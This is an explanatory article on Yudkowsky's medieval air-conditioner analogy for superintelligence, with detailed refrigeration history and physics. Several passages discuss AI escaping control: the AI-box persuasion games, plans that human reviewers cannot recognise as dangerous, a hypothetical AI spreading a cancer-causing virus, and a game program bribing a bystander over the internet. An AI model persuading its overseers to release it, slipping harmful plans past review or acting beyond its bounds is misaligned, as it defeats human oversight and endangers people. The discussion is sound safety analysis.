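# The medieval air-conditioner analogy: technology beyond a civilization's understanding as a model for superintelligence

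## The thought experiment and where it comes from

The medieval air-conditioner analogy is a thought experiment about technology that people could examine in full detail and still not recognise as useful. It comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on the dangers of artificial intelligence, who has used it since 2015. In one of his earliest tellings, somebody from the tenth century has to guess how somebody from the twentieth century might cool a house. The problem is familiar to them, and they make decent suggestions, such as building the house where the weather is cooler or diverting a stream through the living room. They do not suggest an air conditioner. Yudkowsky's point is that even if they happened to imagine the exact blueprint of one, they would have no reason to expect it to cool a room, because it depends on facts they have never heard of, including how pressure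 relates to temperature and that electricity can run a motor.

Yudkowsky uses this to model how people might relate to a superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. If the analogy holds, such a mind could succeed with a plan that people had read in full and dismissed as pointless.

### Yudkowsky and superintelligence

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. In his TED talk *Will superintelligent AI end the world?* (2023), he said he had worked on the subject since 2001. He described the task, now called alignment, as shaping the preferences and behaviour of a powerful artificial mind so that it does not kill everyone. He has considerably influenced the companies that build AI, partly in ways he did not welcome. He and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, recall in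 their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that MIRI introduced two founders of what became Google DeepMind to their first major funder. They also write that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has credited Yudkowsky with a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

Yudkowsky does not build AI systems himself. A lay reader who reviewed the book in *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider* counts this against him and Soares. The reviewer describes their expertise as conceptual and philosophical, and adds that many people who work on current systems find their views reasonable but too pessimistic. The air-conditioner example is part of this conceptual work. Yudkowsky ran no experiment and cites no medieval text, so the example persuades only if he has described the past correctly and if the past resembles the case of superintelligence.

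The book's short definition of superintelligence is a machine intelligence that "exceeds every human at almost every mental task". Its longer definition replaces mental tasks with problems of prediction, which means working out what will happen, and steering, which means finding the actions that lead to a chosen outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares restrict the comparison to problems where it is possible to do much better than people do. This excludes noughts and crosses, since a person who knows the basic strategy can always force a draw. Neither definition requires the machine to be conscious or to think like a human.

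Other writers use "superintelligence" more loosely. Newport's sceptical essay *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* describes Yudkowsky's worry as being about systems so much smarter than humans that nobody could hope to contain or control them. That is a fair account of Yudkowsky's fear, but it would be a poor definition here. It would assume that a mind with much greater abilities would also be hard to contain, which is what the air-conditioner analogy is supposed to give a reason for thinking.

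The analogy doesn't show whether anyone will build such a mind. Lawfare's review of the book explains why Yudkowsky and Soares expect one at some uncertain date. They argue that some company executives openly plan to build superintelligence and have strong profit motives to succeed, that AI systems might take over AI research and speed it up, and that no law of physics keeps silicon minds below biological ones forever.

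### The published versions

Two versions of the scene appeared in 2015 on Arbital, a now-closed website of linked explanatory articles, for which Yudkowsky wrote a large set of pages on AI alignment. Many of those pages define a single term, and the air conditioner was first used in the literature to illustrate two such definitions.

The tenth-century scene illustrates what Yudkowsky calls strong cognitive uncontainability. Roughly, an agent is strongly uncontainable if we would not expect its best plans to work even if somebody told us what they were. In an early draft, Yudkowsky claimed only that the twentieth century was uncontainable for the tenth "on the problem of home cooling", but he later cut those words, so the claim covers the two centuries in general. He also suggests that if people today applied all of modern science and a great deal of money to most real-world problems, the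 best solutions would "arguably" be ones that nobody in the tenth century could have verified. This claim is much broader than the one about cooling houses, and he offers no survey of problems to support it. Many good modern solutions, such as a better plough, would have made sense to a tenth-century person immediately, though boiling drinking water might have puzzled them.

The other page, Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, covers the broader case of any agent whose possible strategies we cannot all hold in mind. Yudkowsky begins with chess. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would move could play at least as well by making the predicted moves. A weaker player therefore cannot predict a stronger one's play in detail. Yudkowsky calls this Vingean unpredictability, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

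Yudkowsky introduces the air conditioner where chess stops being a good analogy. A beaten chess player knows all the rules and, with enough time, can go back over the winning line and see why it won. This version is set in the eleventh century, whose people don't know some of the rules an air conditioner relies on. They would understand a proposal to bring cool water from the river and run it over surfaces near the house, but a sketch of an air conditioner would mean nothing to them. As in the tenth-century version, they have to judge the design before anyone explains how it works. Yudkowsky also specifies that nobody switches the machine on for them, which the tenth-century version leaves unstated. The example has to rule out both an explanation and a demonstration because they are the two easiest ways to find out what a strange device does.

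By 2018 Yudkowsky was using the scene in argument. MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018) is the transcript of a podcast in which Harris, a writer and broadcaster, raised a common reply to worries about AI, that we could keep the machine in a box with no internet connection and unplug it if it misbehaves. Yudkowsky answered that two people on a mailing list had once told him they would never let an AI out of such a box. He played the AI in a typed conversation with each of them, promising to pay the first $10 and the second $20 if he failed. Each afterwards sent a signed message admitting that he had let Yudkowsky out.

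By prior agreement, nobody has revealed what was said in those conversations. Two games against volunteers, with no public record, are weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do. But the secrecy was useful to Yudkowsky, because a listener who cannot work out how he won is in much the same position as a gatekeeper who declares in advance that nothing could persuade him.

He then turned to the Middle Ages, and the spoken version makes explicit a contrast that the Arbital pages only imply. A medieval person shown towels arranged so that water evaporates from them might well see the point, because they know that sweat cools the skin. Shown the design of an air conditioner with a compressor, they would, in Yudkowsky's comparison, have no more confidence in it than in a "mystic pentagram". The difficulty comes from not knowing the regularities of the world that explain why the design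 works, rather than from its novelty or clever arrangement. Yudkowsky applied the lesson to the human brain, which he takes to be full of regularities that nobody yet knows and that a superintelligence could exploit.

He applied the analogy the same way in writing in 2022, in a numbered list of 43 reasons for expecting advanced AI to kill everyone. In item 36, he moves the scene to the thirteenth century and calls the air conditioner "magic" because people there could see the correct design before anyone built it and still not understand why the air should come out cold. He argues that human minds are similarly ill-understood, so locking an AI in a box can work only if the AI is fairly weak. Here the example supports a conclusion about a safety measure, whereas seven years earlier it had illustrated a definition.

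The scenario changed a year later. After Yudkowsky's TED talk, the host asked him to sketch one or two ways an AI might escape human control. Yudkowsky asked the audience to imagine sending the design of an air conditioner back to the eleventh century, with enough detail for people there to build it. They build it and are surprised when cold air comes out.

This version makes a weaker claim about the medieval observers than the others do. In the 2015 version they had only a drawing, but here they have a working machine, and they can feel the cold air without a theory of gases. After one afternoon they would know that the device cools a room, though not why, and they might start to experiment with it. Being surprised by an air conditioner does them no harm, but Yudkowsky is concerned with plans that allow no harmless trial run. In his 2022 list, he argues that humanity has to get alignment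 right on the first attempt at a dangerous level of ability, because a failure would leave nobody to learn from it.

Different versions of the thought experiment are set in the tenth, eleventh or thirteenth century, and the modern period they compare it with is sometimes the twentieth century and sometimes the twenty-first. Yudkowsky seems to mean any period before the relevant physics was known, and his telling doesn't draw on what people in a given century knew about heat and cold.

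### The 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares take up the underlying idea in chapter six of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which is about who would win a conflict between humanity and a superintelligence. *We'd Lose*, the chapter's page on the book's website, lists as one of its topics the objection that they are imagining impossible science-fiction technology, since even a superintelligence cannot break the laws of physics. The air conditioner would be a good reply, because it breaks no law of physics but would have looked impossible or pointless to someone who did not know those laws.

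AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) uses chess as the illustration instead. Nobody can predict which moves Stockfish, a strong chess program, will play against a human opponent, but everyone can be sure that it will win. The book argues that people can likewise be confident that a superintelligence would defeat them, even if they don't know its strategy or what "strange future technologies" it would invent. Chess supports confidence in the outcome better than the air conditioner does, because Stockfish has a long record of beating people. It gives less support to the claim about strange technologies, because Stockfish wins by rules that its opponent already knows.

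Yudkowsky has also used a comparison with higher stakes. *Foyle's Shortform* collects AI-extracted quotations from his interview on the podcast *Modern Wisdom*. In one of them, an Aztec on the coast watches a ship approach that is bigger than any his people could build. A companion is unworried, because only so many men fit on a ship and the Aztec warriors are strong. Another points out that people who build better ships may have better weapons too, perhaps even "magic sticks". Unlike the medieval householder, the Aztecs can see the ship and guess from it that its builders have other advantages, even with no idea how a gun works. The comparison also includes an adversary, whereas the person with the air conditioner only wants a cool room.

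### Why it matters whether people can understand a plan beforehand

One natural way to use a very capable AI safely would be to have it write out its plans and act on them only after the people in charge have read and approved them. This depends on the readers being able to tell what a plan would do. If a superintelligence's plans resemble the diverted stream or the wet towels, careful readers may be able to tell, even if they could never have thought of the plans themselves. If the plans resemble the compressor, readers can study every line and still miss the effect that matters. They might then reject a valuable plan because it looks useless or, worse, approve a harmful one because they see no danger in it.

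Sceptics often ask, as the TED host did, how exactly a machine would defeat humanity, and they take a vague answer as a sign that there is no good one. Part of Yudkowsky's reply is that any scenario he can describe will understate the danger, since it has to make sense to him and his audience. This is true of the story in his own book. As The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* outlines it, an AI releases a virus that seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers, knowing that people will turn to the AI for cures. A reader may find this far-fetched but can understand every step, so it doesn't illustrate the analogy's point about technology beyond our understanding.

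An obvious weakness of this argument is that a person who says the real plan would be beyond anyone's understanding doesn't have to describe it, and could use the same excuse to predict almost anything. Yudkowsky does accept some limits. In the conversation with Harris, he allowed that people can rule out every surprise in a game as small as noughts and crosses, and that well-established physics, if correct, makes some things impossible for any mind. Most of what people do falls between those limits, where the analogy's conclusion still needs support.

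Whether the analogy holds depends on two questions. The first is what the example shows about the past, which depends on how an air conditioner works, what a person of the tenth century would have made of its parts, and how people have behaved when they met machines they could not explain. The second is whether the lesson carries over to superintelligence. People of the tenth century had the same kind of brain as people of the twentieth, and a few physics lessons would have let them follow the blueprint. A superintelligence would have a different kind of mind from ours, and it would face people who already know a great deal of physics and have established ways of testing what they do not understand. Some of these differences make the medieval comparison look too pessimistic, and others make it look too optimistic.

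## How an air conditioner works and what a tenth-century reader would lack

An air conditioner moves heat from the inside of a building to the outside. Heat flows by itself only from warmer things to cooler ones, but when people want an air conditioner, it is usually hotter outside than in the room. The machine therefore uses a fluid, the refrigerant, that is colder than the room while indoors and hotter than the outside air while outdoors. Most air conditioners do this by the vapour-compression cycle, in which the refrigerant circulates through a sealed loop of pipe, evaporating at low pressure and condensing at high pressure.

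### The vapour-compression cycle

Penn State's course page *How Air Conditioners Work* divides the loop into four parts. The evaporator is a coil of pipe on the indoor side. Cold liquid refrigerant enters it at low pressure, a fan blows room air across it, and the liquid absorbs heat from the air and boils. The air returns to the room cooler and drier, because some of its moisture condenses on the cold metal and drains away. The vapour then enters the compressor, a pump that squeezes it to a much higher pressure and makes it hot. In the condenser, a coil on the outdoor side, another fan blows outside air over the pipe, and the vapour gives up its heat and turns back into liquid. This liquid, still under high pressure, passes through a small opening called the expansion valve, where its pressure drops suddenly and it becomes cold enough to enter the evaporator again.

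Manufacturers have widely used R-134a as a refrigerant in cars and refrigerators. LibreTexts' *Thermodynamic Properties of R134a* gives its boiling point as about −26 °C under 100 kilopascals (kPa), roughly the pressure of the atmosphere, so a dish of it in an ordinary room would boil away. The boiling point rises to 5 °C under 350 kPa and 45 °C under 1,160 kPa. At a given pressure, the vapour condenses at the same temperature as the liquid boils, so an engineer can choose where the refrigerant absorbs and releases heat by choosing two pressures. If the room is at 25 °C and the street at 35 °C, refrigerant at 5 °C will absorb heat from the room and refrigerant at 45 °C will release it to the street.

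The table below follows one kilogram of R-134a around the loop. Enthalpy measures the energy the flowing fluid carries, so the difference between two rows is the heat or work added or removed at that step.

| Point in the loop | Pressure | Temperature | State | Enthalpy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the evaporator | 350 kPa | 5 °C | Vapour | 401.5 kJ/kg |
| Leaving the compressor | 1,160 kPa | About 49 °C | Vapour | About 426.4 kJ/kg |
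| Leaving the condenser | 1,160 kPa | 45 °C | Liquid | 263.9 kJ/kg |
| Leaving the expansion valve | 350 kPa | 5 °C | About 71% liquid, 29% vapour | 263.9 kJ/kg |

The compressor's figures assume an ideal machine with no friction. At the expansion valve, the refrigerant's temperature falls by 40 degrees while its enthalpy stays the same. The temperature falls because part of the liquid boils as the pressure drops, taking heat from the rest.

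In the evaporator, each kilogram of refrigerant takes 401.5 − 263.9 = 137.6 kJ of heat out of the room air. The compressor adds 426.4 − 401.5 = 24.9 kJ of work, and the condenser has to release the total, 162.5 kJ. The machine therefore removes about 5.5 units of heat from the room for every unit of work the compressor does. Energy is still conserved, because the machine moves heat that was already in the room. A unit that removes 3.5 kilowatts of heat, which is typical for a large room, would circulate about 25 grams of refrigerant a second and need at least 0.63 kilowatts for its compressor.

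The second law of thermodynamics limits this ratio. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *A Brief History of Refrigeration* (2022) traces the law to a treatise that the Frenchman Sadi Carnot published in 1824. For a machine that takes in heat at one temperature and gives it out at a higher one, the limit is the lower temperature, measured from absolute zero, divided by the difference between the two. Here that is 278/40, or about 7. The ideal cycle in the table reaches around 80% of that limit, and real compressors do worse. The limit for a machine working directly between a room at 25 °C and a street at 35 °C would be about 30, but heat passes slowly through a coil barely colder than the air around it, so designers accept the wider temperature gap.

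### How people cooled buildings around 950

A rich person in tenth-century Baghdad would have had better ideas for cooling than the diverted stream in Yudkowsky's story. *Social Life Under the Abbasids* (Ahsan, 1973), a doctoral thesis on ninth-century Iraq, collects descriptions of cooling from the histories, poems and stories of the period.

The most common device was the *khaysh*, a sheet of coarse linen. Servants hung it from the ceiling like a ship's sail, kept it wet and swung it with a cord to send a cool breeze through the room. The caliph al-Mansur lined a domed pavilion with the same cloth, and the palace set aside money for it every year. By the early tenth century soldiers expected it too. One general thought the levy he was allowed to collect in Baghdad was too small for an army used to luxuries such as wet *khaysh*. The tenth-century traveller al-Maqdisi saw a more elaborate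 version at Shiraz, in Persia, where pipes around the room kept the cloth wet. A cheaper version appears in a humorous book about misers by the ninth-century writer al-Jahiz, in which a man lays soaked rugs on his floor and pours well water over them, so that the hot wind cools as it blows across.

People with more money used ice. In the houses Ahsan describes, porters fanned large slabs of it under the dome of the central room, and the cold air spread through the doorways to the surrounding rooms. A visitor to the physician Jibra'il ibn Bakhtishu at midday in summer reportedly found him in winter clothes, and soon began to shiver. The story comes from a thirteenth-century collection of physicians' lives, written long after Jibra'il's death, and may be exaggerated. But ice was available. Aramco World describes how al-Hajjaj, who governed Iraq around 700, set up a regular trade in snow and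 ice from the mountains of Lebanon and even the Caucasus. Earlier, according to Ahsan's sources, Persian kings had rested at midday in rooms with ice or snow packed between double walls.

Wealthy Iraqis retreated in summer to underground rooms, some with pools or running water. *Cooling devices in the Abbasid era (Badhang as a model)* (Dalli, 2017) reports that the wind tower, a shaft that catches the breeze above the roof and sends it down into the rooms, came from Persia and appeared in Arab lands in the Abbasid era. The Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Bādgīr* explains that the air cools the people below by convection and evaporation. In ports on the Persian Gulf, householders increase the cooling by throwing water over bamboo screens across the vents. The historian Nasser Rabbat told The World (2022) that people also put clay water jars or a wet cloth in the path of the air. The basic method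 was old by 950, though few of these accounts can date a particular refinement to that year, and the oldest surviving towers at Yazd were built several centuries later.

Some people could chill water without ice or wind. The International Institute of Refrigeration, citing the Arabic writer Ibn Abi Usaibia, says that people in India used salts to do this in the fourth century. Certain salts absorb heat as they dissolve, and the institute supposes that somebody discovered this by accident.

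The tenth century was closer to the air conditioner than the story suggests. Wet linen cools a room because water takes heat from the air as it evaporates, and the refrigerant in an evaporator coil does the same. Yudkowsky concedes something like this in the podcast version, where his medieval person understands the wet towels. Knowing about wet linen might not have helped much with the drawing, however. Everyone who sat under a *khaysh* could see that the air had to touch something wet, but in an air conditioner the refrigerant evaporates inside a sealed pipe and the air touches only metal. Learned people of the time also tended to follow Greek philosophy in treating coldness as a natural quality of water, which would have given them no reason to look for a liquid that boils.

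### The missing facts and their dates

Even a practised user of the *khaysh* did not know how much heat a vapour carries away, or that the vapour releases this heat when it condenses. Vapour from a wet cloth simply drifts out of the window, but an air conditioner reuses its refrigerant, which must release the room's heat outdoors to become liquid again.

Two Scottish chemists supplied most of this knowledge. In 1755 William Cullen made a little ice by evaporating water under a bell jar. In *William Cullen, 1710-1790, and the first vacuum-ice, produced by evaporation*, Bürger (2010) calls Cullen's method an open circuit, meaning that the vapour did not come back. Cullen's pupil Joseph Black worked out where the heat went. Black recalls in *Lectures on the Elements of Chemistry* (published in 1803, after his death) that everyone had assumed a liquid at its boiling point needed only a little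 more heat to turn into vapour. He objected that a whole pan of water would then explode like gunpowder. Instead it boils away slowly, because each part must first absorb a great deal of heat, yet a thermometer in the steam reads no higher than one in the water. Black called the absorbed heat latent heat, and argued that the same quantity comes out again when the vapour condenses. By 1797 the Encyclopaedia Britannica described the cooling effect of evaporating water, alcohol and ether.

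A tenth-century reader would also have had no idea that boiling point depends on pressure, which lets one fluid boil in a cool room and condense in a hot street. Ordinary life around 950 offered almost no hint of this. People boiled water in open pots at nearly the same pressure every time, and without a thermometer, which scholars developed only in the seventeenth century, they couldn't tell that one pot was boiling at a lower temperature than another. Chemists were using the effect by 1755, since Cullen's ice depended on low pressure. In *The Abortion of the Young Steam Engineer's Guide* (1805), the American engineer Oliver Evans wrote that water boils at 70 °F (21 °C) in a vacuum and at 212 °F (100 °C) under the normal weight of the atmosphere.

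Compressing a gas heats it, and some people in the tenth century may have known more about this than scholars did. The fire piston, an old Southeast Asian device of uncertain age, is a small closed cylinder with tinder inside. Slamming the piston down heats the trapped air enough to light the tinder. Its users could see the effect, though they had no reason to connect it with cooling. European natural philosophers had studied both the heating and the cooling of air before they took an interest in the device, according to *The Fire Piston and Its Origins in Europe* (Fox, 1969). In June 1800 the English chemist John Dalton read his *Experiments and observations on the heat and cold* produced by compressing and expanding air. These effects are enough to make a cooling machine. In the 1850s the American physician John Gorrie patented one that compressed air, cooled it and let it expand, chilling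 brine to −7 °C, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration.

Nobody in 950 knew that electricity could drive a motor. Michael Faraday first got continuous motion from an electric current in 1821, and useful motors came later. Yudkowsky lists this among the missing facts, but it matters least because anything that turns a shaft could replace the motor. Evans meant to use a steam engine "or any other power". Replacing the motor in the drawing with a water wheel would have removed the difficulty for most tenth-century readers, but the coils would have been no easier to understand.

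The contents of the pipe would have been harder to work out. A medieval reader who saw a loop of tubing in the drawing would naturally have assumed that it held water. The earliest vapour-compression machines ran on ethyl ether, and the International Institute of Refrigeration dates the first fluorocarbon refrigerants, the family that includes R-134a, to 1930. Even if the drawing had named the fluid, the reader could not have learned from the name how easily it boils.

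A person can use these regularities without understanding why they hold. Evans, for example, described the whole cycle in 1805 while holding some mistaken views about heat. In his design, a glass globe of ether sits in the water to be cooled. One pump draws off the vapour, so the ether boils at low pressure and takes heat from the water. Another pump forces the vapour into a vessel standing in other water, where it loses heat and becomes liquid again. A tap, the "ether-cock", lets the liquid back into the globe. In modern terms, the globe is an evaporator, the pumps are a compressor, the vessel is a condenser and the tap is an expansion valve. Grace's Guide, an online history of British engineering, calls Evans's design the first detailed and theoretically coherent one for a refrigerator of this kind.

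But Evans thought that heat was an elementary substance, and that empty space could hold more of it in hidden form than filled space could. He dismissed Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, as an error. On why the pressure of steam climbs so steeply with temperature, he wrote that "it is enough for us to know by experience that it is so", though he added that engineers should not rest until they had the reason. His machine would still work, because it relied on how ether behaves when a pump lowers the pressure above it.

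There is no evidence that Evans built it, according to *Perkins Vapor-Compression Cycle for Refrigeration*, a historic landmark notice from the American engineering society ASME. His associate Jacob Perkins patented a closed machine of this type in England in 1834, and the engineer John Hague built and demonstrated it the next year. James Harrison, a Scot in Australia, made the first ones to succeed in industry, under patents from the mid-1850s. Willis Carrier, the American usually credited with modern air conditioning, designed his first system in 1902. He applied a cycle that engineers had understood for decades, and his work relied on no new fact about nature.

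### Sending a drawing, instructions, a machine or a textbook

How much a tenth-century person could conclude depends on what they receive. A reader given only a drawing, with labels in a familiar language but no explanation, could identify quite a lot. Anyone who had used a fan would understand wheels that push air, and a compressor is a kind of piston pump, which Chinese soldiers were already using to spray burning oil in 919. A reader who had sat in one of the piped rooms at Shiraz might even guess that the machine cooled by running cold water through the pipes.

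The reader would guess its purpose correctly but still wouldn't expect it to work. The drawing shows only a closed loop, with no well, stream or ice store, and any cold water sealed inside would soon be as warm as the room. Given everything the reader knew, this objection would be sound. Yudkowsky's claim holds here even for somebody intelligent, interested and experienced in cooling houses.

The version he told after his TED talk includes instructions for building the machine. The tenth century had no industry capable of making the parts, but even if builders had them, they would start with hardly more reason to expect cold air than the reader of the drawing, and would be doing a great deal of work on trust. It is hard to write the instructions without giving something away, though, because they have to say that the pipes must be airtight, that one coil goes outdoors, and that the liquid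 must boil away very easily. A builder who spilled some ether on one hand while filling the loop would feel intense cold and might begin to understand what the machine does. If not, the builders would find out whether it works when they switched it on.

A finished unit with its own source of power would require neither the labour nor the trust. Besides the cold air on one side, they would notice hot air coming out of the other. The hot air is the more useful observation, because it suggests that the machine carries something from one side to the other. They could test the idea by standing the whole unit in the middle of a closed room. In the worked example, every kilogram of refrigerant would take 137.6 kJ out of the air and put 162.5 kJ back, so the room would get warmer, whereas it would get cooler if the hot side were outdoors. A few days of this could teach them a dependable rule for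 using the machine, but not how to repair it when the refrigerant leaked. Even now, experience with the machine doesn't settle every question, since owners still argue about how well portable single-hose units cool a room.

The last case is a unit that comes with a textbook. Some of the book's claims would be easy to check in Baghdad. Black reports that when he put a lump of ice into an equal quantity of water at 176 °F (80 °C), the result was water just about to freeze. Anyone with access to the ice trade could roughly repeat this without a thermometer by mixing equal weights of ice and very hot water and putting a hand in. The result would be hard to explain unless melting absorbs a large amount of heat. Black also cited the slow melting of ice in ice-houses, which Iraqis knew well. The facts about pressure would take longer to check, since the reader would need an airtight vessel and a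 good pump, but the reader could compare the book with the unit itself. Within some years, a few patient people could probably understand the machine well enough to judge a drawing of a different one.

Changing what the recipients get therefore makes a much larger difference to Yudkowsky's argument than changing the century from the tenth to the thirteenth.

The drawing alone would have become readable in the second half of the eighteenth century. In 1755, Cullen could have made sense of the evaporator and the suction side of the pump, since he had made ice in much the same way. But he would not have understood the outdoor coil without Black's discovery that a condensing vapour gives back its heat. From about the 1770s, a chemist who knew both men's work could probably have predicted cold air, provided that the labels gave the pressures and described the liquid. By 1805 Evans certainly could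 have, because he had drawn up the machine himself. Before the 1750s, the best-informed people in Europe, including Isaac Newton, who worked on thermometers and died in 1727, would have lacked the same central fact as the reader in Baghdad.

People could read a design and still not believe it. When Evans asked the Pennsylvania legislature in 1786 for exclusive rights to drive carriages by steam, the members refused because they thought him deranged. Maryland granted his request, reasoning that it could injure no man and might produce something useful. In 1795 he sent drawings of his engine to England for engineers to look at, "all without effect". His readers were much better prepared to judge steam engines than refrigerators, and almost thirty years passed between his design for a cooling machine and Perkins's patent on a version of it.

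## Unrecognisable solutions and the argument built on them

The reader in Baghdad reasons soundly and still misjudges the drawing of the air conditioner. Yudkowsky's term "strong cognitive uncontainability" applies to the drawing's sender. An agent is strongly uncontainable for an observer if it can find effective plans that the observer would not expect to work, even when told exactly what they are. To see why they would work, the observer would also have to learn further background facts, meaning the regularities of the world that the plans rely on.

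### The definition in notation

Let *s* be a complete description of a plan, *W* the event that the plan achieves its goal, *K* everything the observer already knows, and *B* the missing background facts. *P*(*W* | *s*, *K*) is then the probability the observer gives to success after reading the plan, and *p*(*s*) is the plan's real chance of success if somebody carries it out as described. The agent is strongly uncontainable if it can find a plan for which

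- *P*(*W* | *s*, *K*) is low,
- *p*(*s*) is high, and
- *P*(*W* | *s*, *K*, *B*) is high.

To illustrate with invented numbers, the reader in Baghdad might give the drawing a 2% chance of cooling a room, when its real chance is close to 100% if the parts match the drawing. *B* includes the facts that a condensing vapour gives back its heat, that boiling point rises with pressure, and that the liquid in the pipe boils far below room temperature. A careful reader who learned all of this might raise that estimate to 90%. Learning only part of it might not help much, as Cullen's difficulty with the outdoor coil shows.

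Yudkowsky does not specify what counts as "low". His definition uses a plan's expected efficacy rather than its probability of success, so it covers a machine that the observer expects to cool the room by one degree but that cools it by fifteen.

The notation needs two restrictions that he leaves implicit. One is that *B* must consist of general facts. If *B* could include the bare statement that the plan works, every surprising plan would qualify, because that statement would always raise the observer's estimate. The relation between pressure and boiling point is general enough, since somebody who learned it could also judge a refrigerator or a pressure cooker.

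The description *s* also has to leave out who proposed the plan. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* compares a chess engine of 1985 with one of 2015. The older engine might lose to a fairly strong amateur, and a person could notice quirks in its play, such as moving the queen too often. When the newer engine makes a move that looks poor, an ordinary player should conclude that they have missed something. A reader in Baghdad could reason about the drawing in the same way. Suppose the reader who gave it a 2% chance of working, or odds of 1 to 49, learns that its senders are a hundred times more likely to send a design that works than one that does not. The odds rise to 100 to 49, or about 67%. The reader now expects the machine to produce cold air but understands it no better than before.

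Trust in a proposer's ability is reassuring only if the proposer wants what the observer wants. An engine's odd move is probably good for the engine, and therefore bad for its opponent. For a hostile agent, the definition's *W* has to be the outcome the agent actually wants, which may not be the one it announces. A person can also recognise one effect of a plan and miss another. A reader who accepted that an early ether machine would cool a room might still not have known that leaking ether vapour can explode.

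### Predicting, inventing, recognising and understanding

People who discuss minds smarter than ours often confuse four ways we can fail: we may be unable to predict what the agent will do, to invent its solution, to recognise the solution when shown it, or to understand it even after being taught. Strong uncontainability concerns the third. Each failure can occur without the later ones.

Vernor Vinge encountered the problem of prediction when he tried to write something close to a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. *Vingean uncertainty* quotes his account, in which the editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits the rule that a weaker player cannot predict a stronger one's exact moves to domains too complicated for perfect play. A reader commented on that page that a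 person could, in theory, predict every move Deep Blue makes by working through its program on paper. That is true, but the reader admitted that the calculations would take an unfeasible amount of time, and the rule is about prediction without such aids.

As with Stockfish, people can be sure of the result without being able to predict the moves. *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates this with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, a spectator writes down how likely Deep Blue is to make each legal move. If there are 20 legal moves and the spectator has no idea which it will choose, each gets 5%. RandomBlue picks its moves at random using these probabilities. The spectator therefore gives the same probabilities for both programs' moves, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A strange move from Deep Blue suggests that it has found something good,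 whereas RandomBlue's strange moves are probably bad.

Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) gives an everyday version. A friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he is confident of arriving because he knows his friend's destination and trusts his friend to know the way. One commenter found this unremarkable, since a thermostat set to 20 °C lets people predict a room's temperature without predicting when the heating will come on. The comparison is fair and suggests that people need no special insight into superior minds for this kind of forecast. They do need to know the goal and have good evidence that the system can reach it, as they do with a chess engine. They may have neither for a future superintelligence.

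A passenger who knows the city well may still be unable to predict the driver's turns if two routes are equally good. The passenger could have planned either route, so someone who can't predict a solution may still be able to invent it.

A good example of a failure to invent comes from robotics. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms, programs that make random changes to a design and keep the versions that score best. One team wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking when damaged, so they had an algorithm search for the fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. They assumed it would find no gait in which the feet never touched the ground. It found one, and the video showed the robot flipping onto its back and walking on its elbows. The team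 had not thought of this, but they needed no new physics to see why it worked. If somebody had suggested it beforehand, they would probably have thought it worth trying.

The medieval observer also fails to recognise the solution, which distinguishes the air conditioner from the robot. But the observer could learn how it works, because the difference between the tenth century and the twentieth is a knowledge gap that teaching could close. Yudkowsky contrasts this with a chimpanzee that comes across an air conditioner. The chimpanzee might learn to sit in front of it on hot days, but no amount of teaching would get it to understand the vapour-compression cycle, because there is a capacity gap between a chimpanzee and an engineer.

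The table sets these two observers beside a chess novice who is playing a strong engine.

| Observer | Predicts the choice? | Could invent the solution? | Recognises it when shown? | Could understand it after teaching? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medieval person with an air conditioner | No | No | No | Yes |
| Chess novice with an engine | Rarely | Rarely | Often not | Often |
| Chimpanzee with an air conditioner | No | No | No | No |

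The novice is harder to classify than the other two. A novice who is shown the engine's best move may well think it is a mistake, so the first two conditions of the definition hold. The third is doubtful, because the novice already knows every rule and lacks only the time and skill to work out what follows from them, not any fact about the world. On a strict reading, then, an engine is uncontainable for the novice but not strongly uncontainable.

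Chess players rely on patterns rather than working everything out from the rules, and a pattern they have never learned can be as much of an obstacle as an unknown law of nature. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for such patterns in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. In one position, most players would continue their attack on the king's side by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to the back row to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. Four top grandmasters tried to solve positions like this, and after studying AlphaZero's choices in some examples, they chose its moves more often.

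The gap between the best human players and AlphaZero was therefore partly a knowledge gap, though the experiment does not show how large that part is. Schut and colleagues name three possible sources of superhuman skill: raw computing power, new ways of reasoning about what people already know, and new knowledge. They set the first aside. They also kept only patterns that another AI had been able to learn, so they had already removed the ones least likely to be teachable.

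### Hard cases for the definition

Noughts and crosses has nine squares, which can be filled in at most 9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 362,880 orders. A patient person could go through them all and would then know the value of every possible move, so no plan in this game can satisfy the definition's first two conditions together.

This is true only of the game as a mathematical object. In *Logical game*, Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine that the universe has shrunk to the board and two players, with the rules of the game as its laws of physics. In an actual room, a player can bribe or drug the opponent, or move the pieces when nobody is looking. Arbital describes a noughts-and-crosses program that uses its own transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch the human player. The story is far-fetched, but it shows that a person who says a machine is containable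 has to say what the machine can affect, and they can't work that out from the game alone, even if they know it completely.

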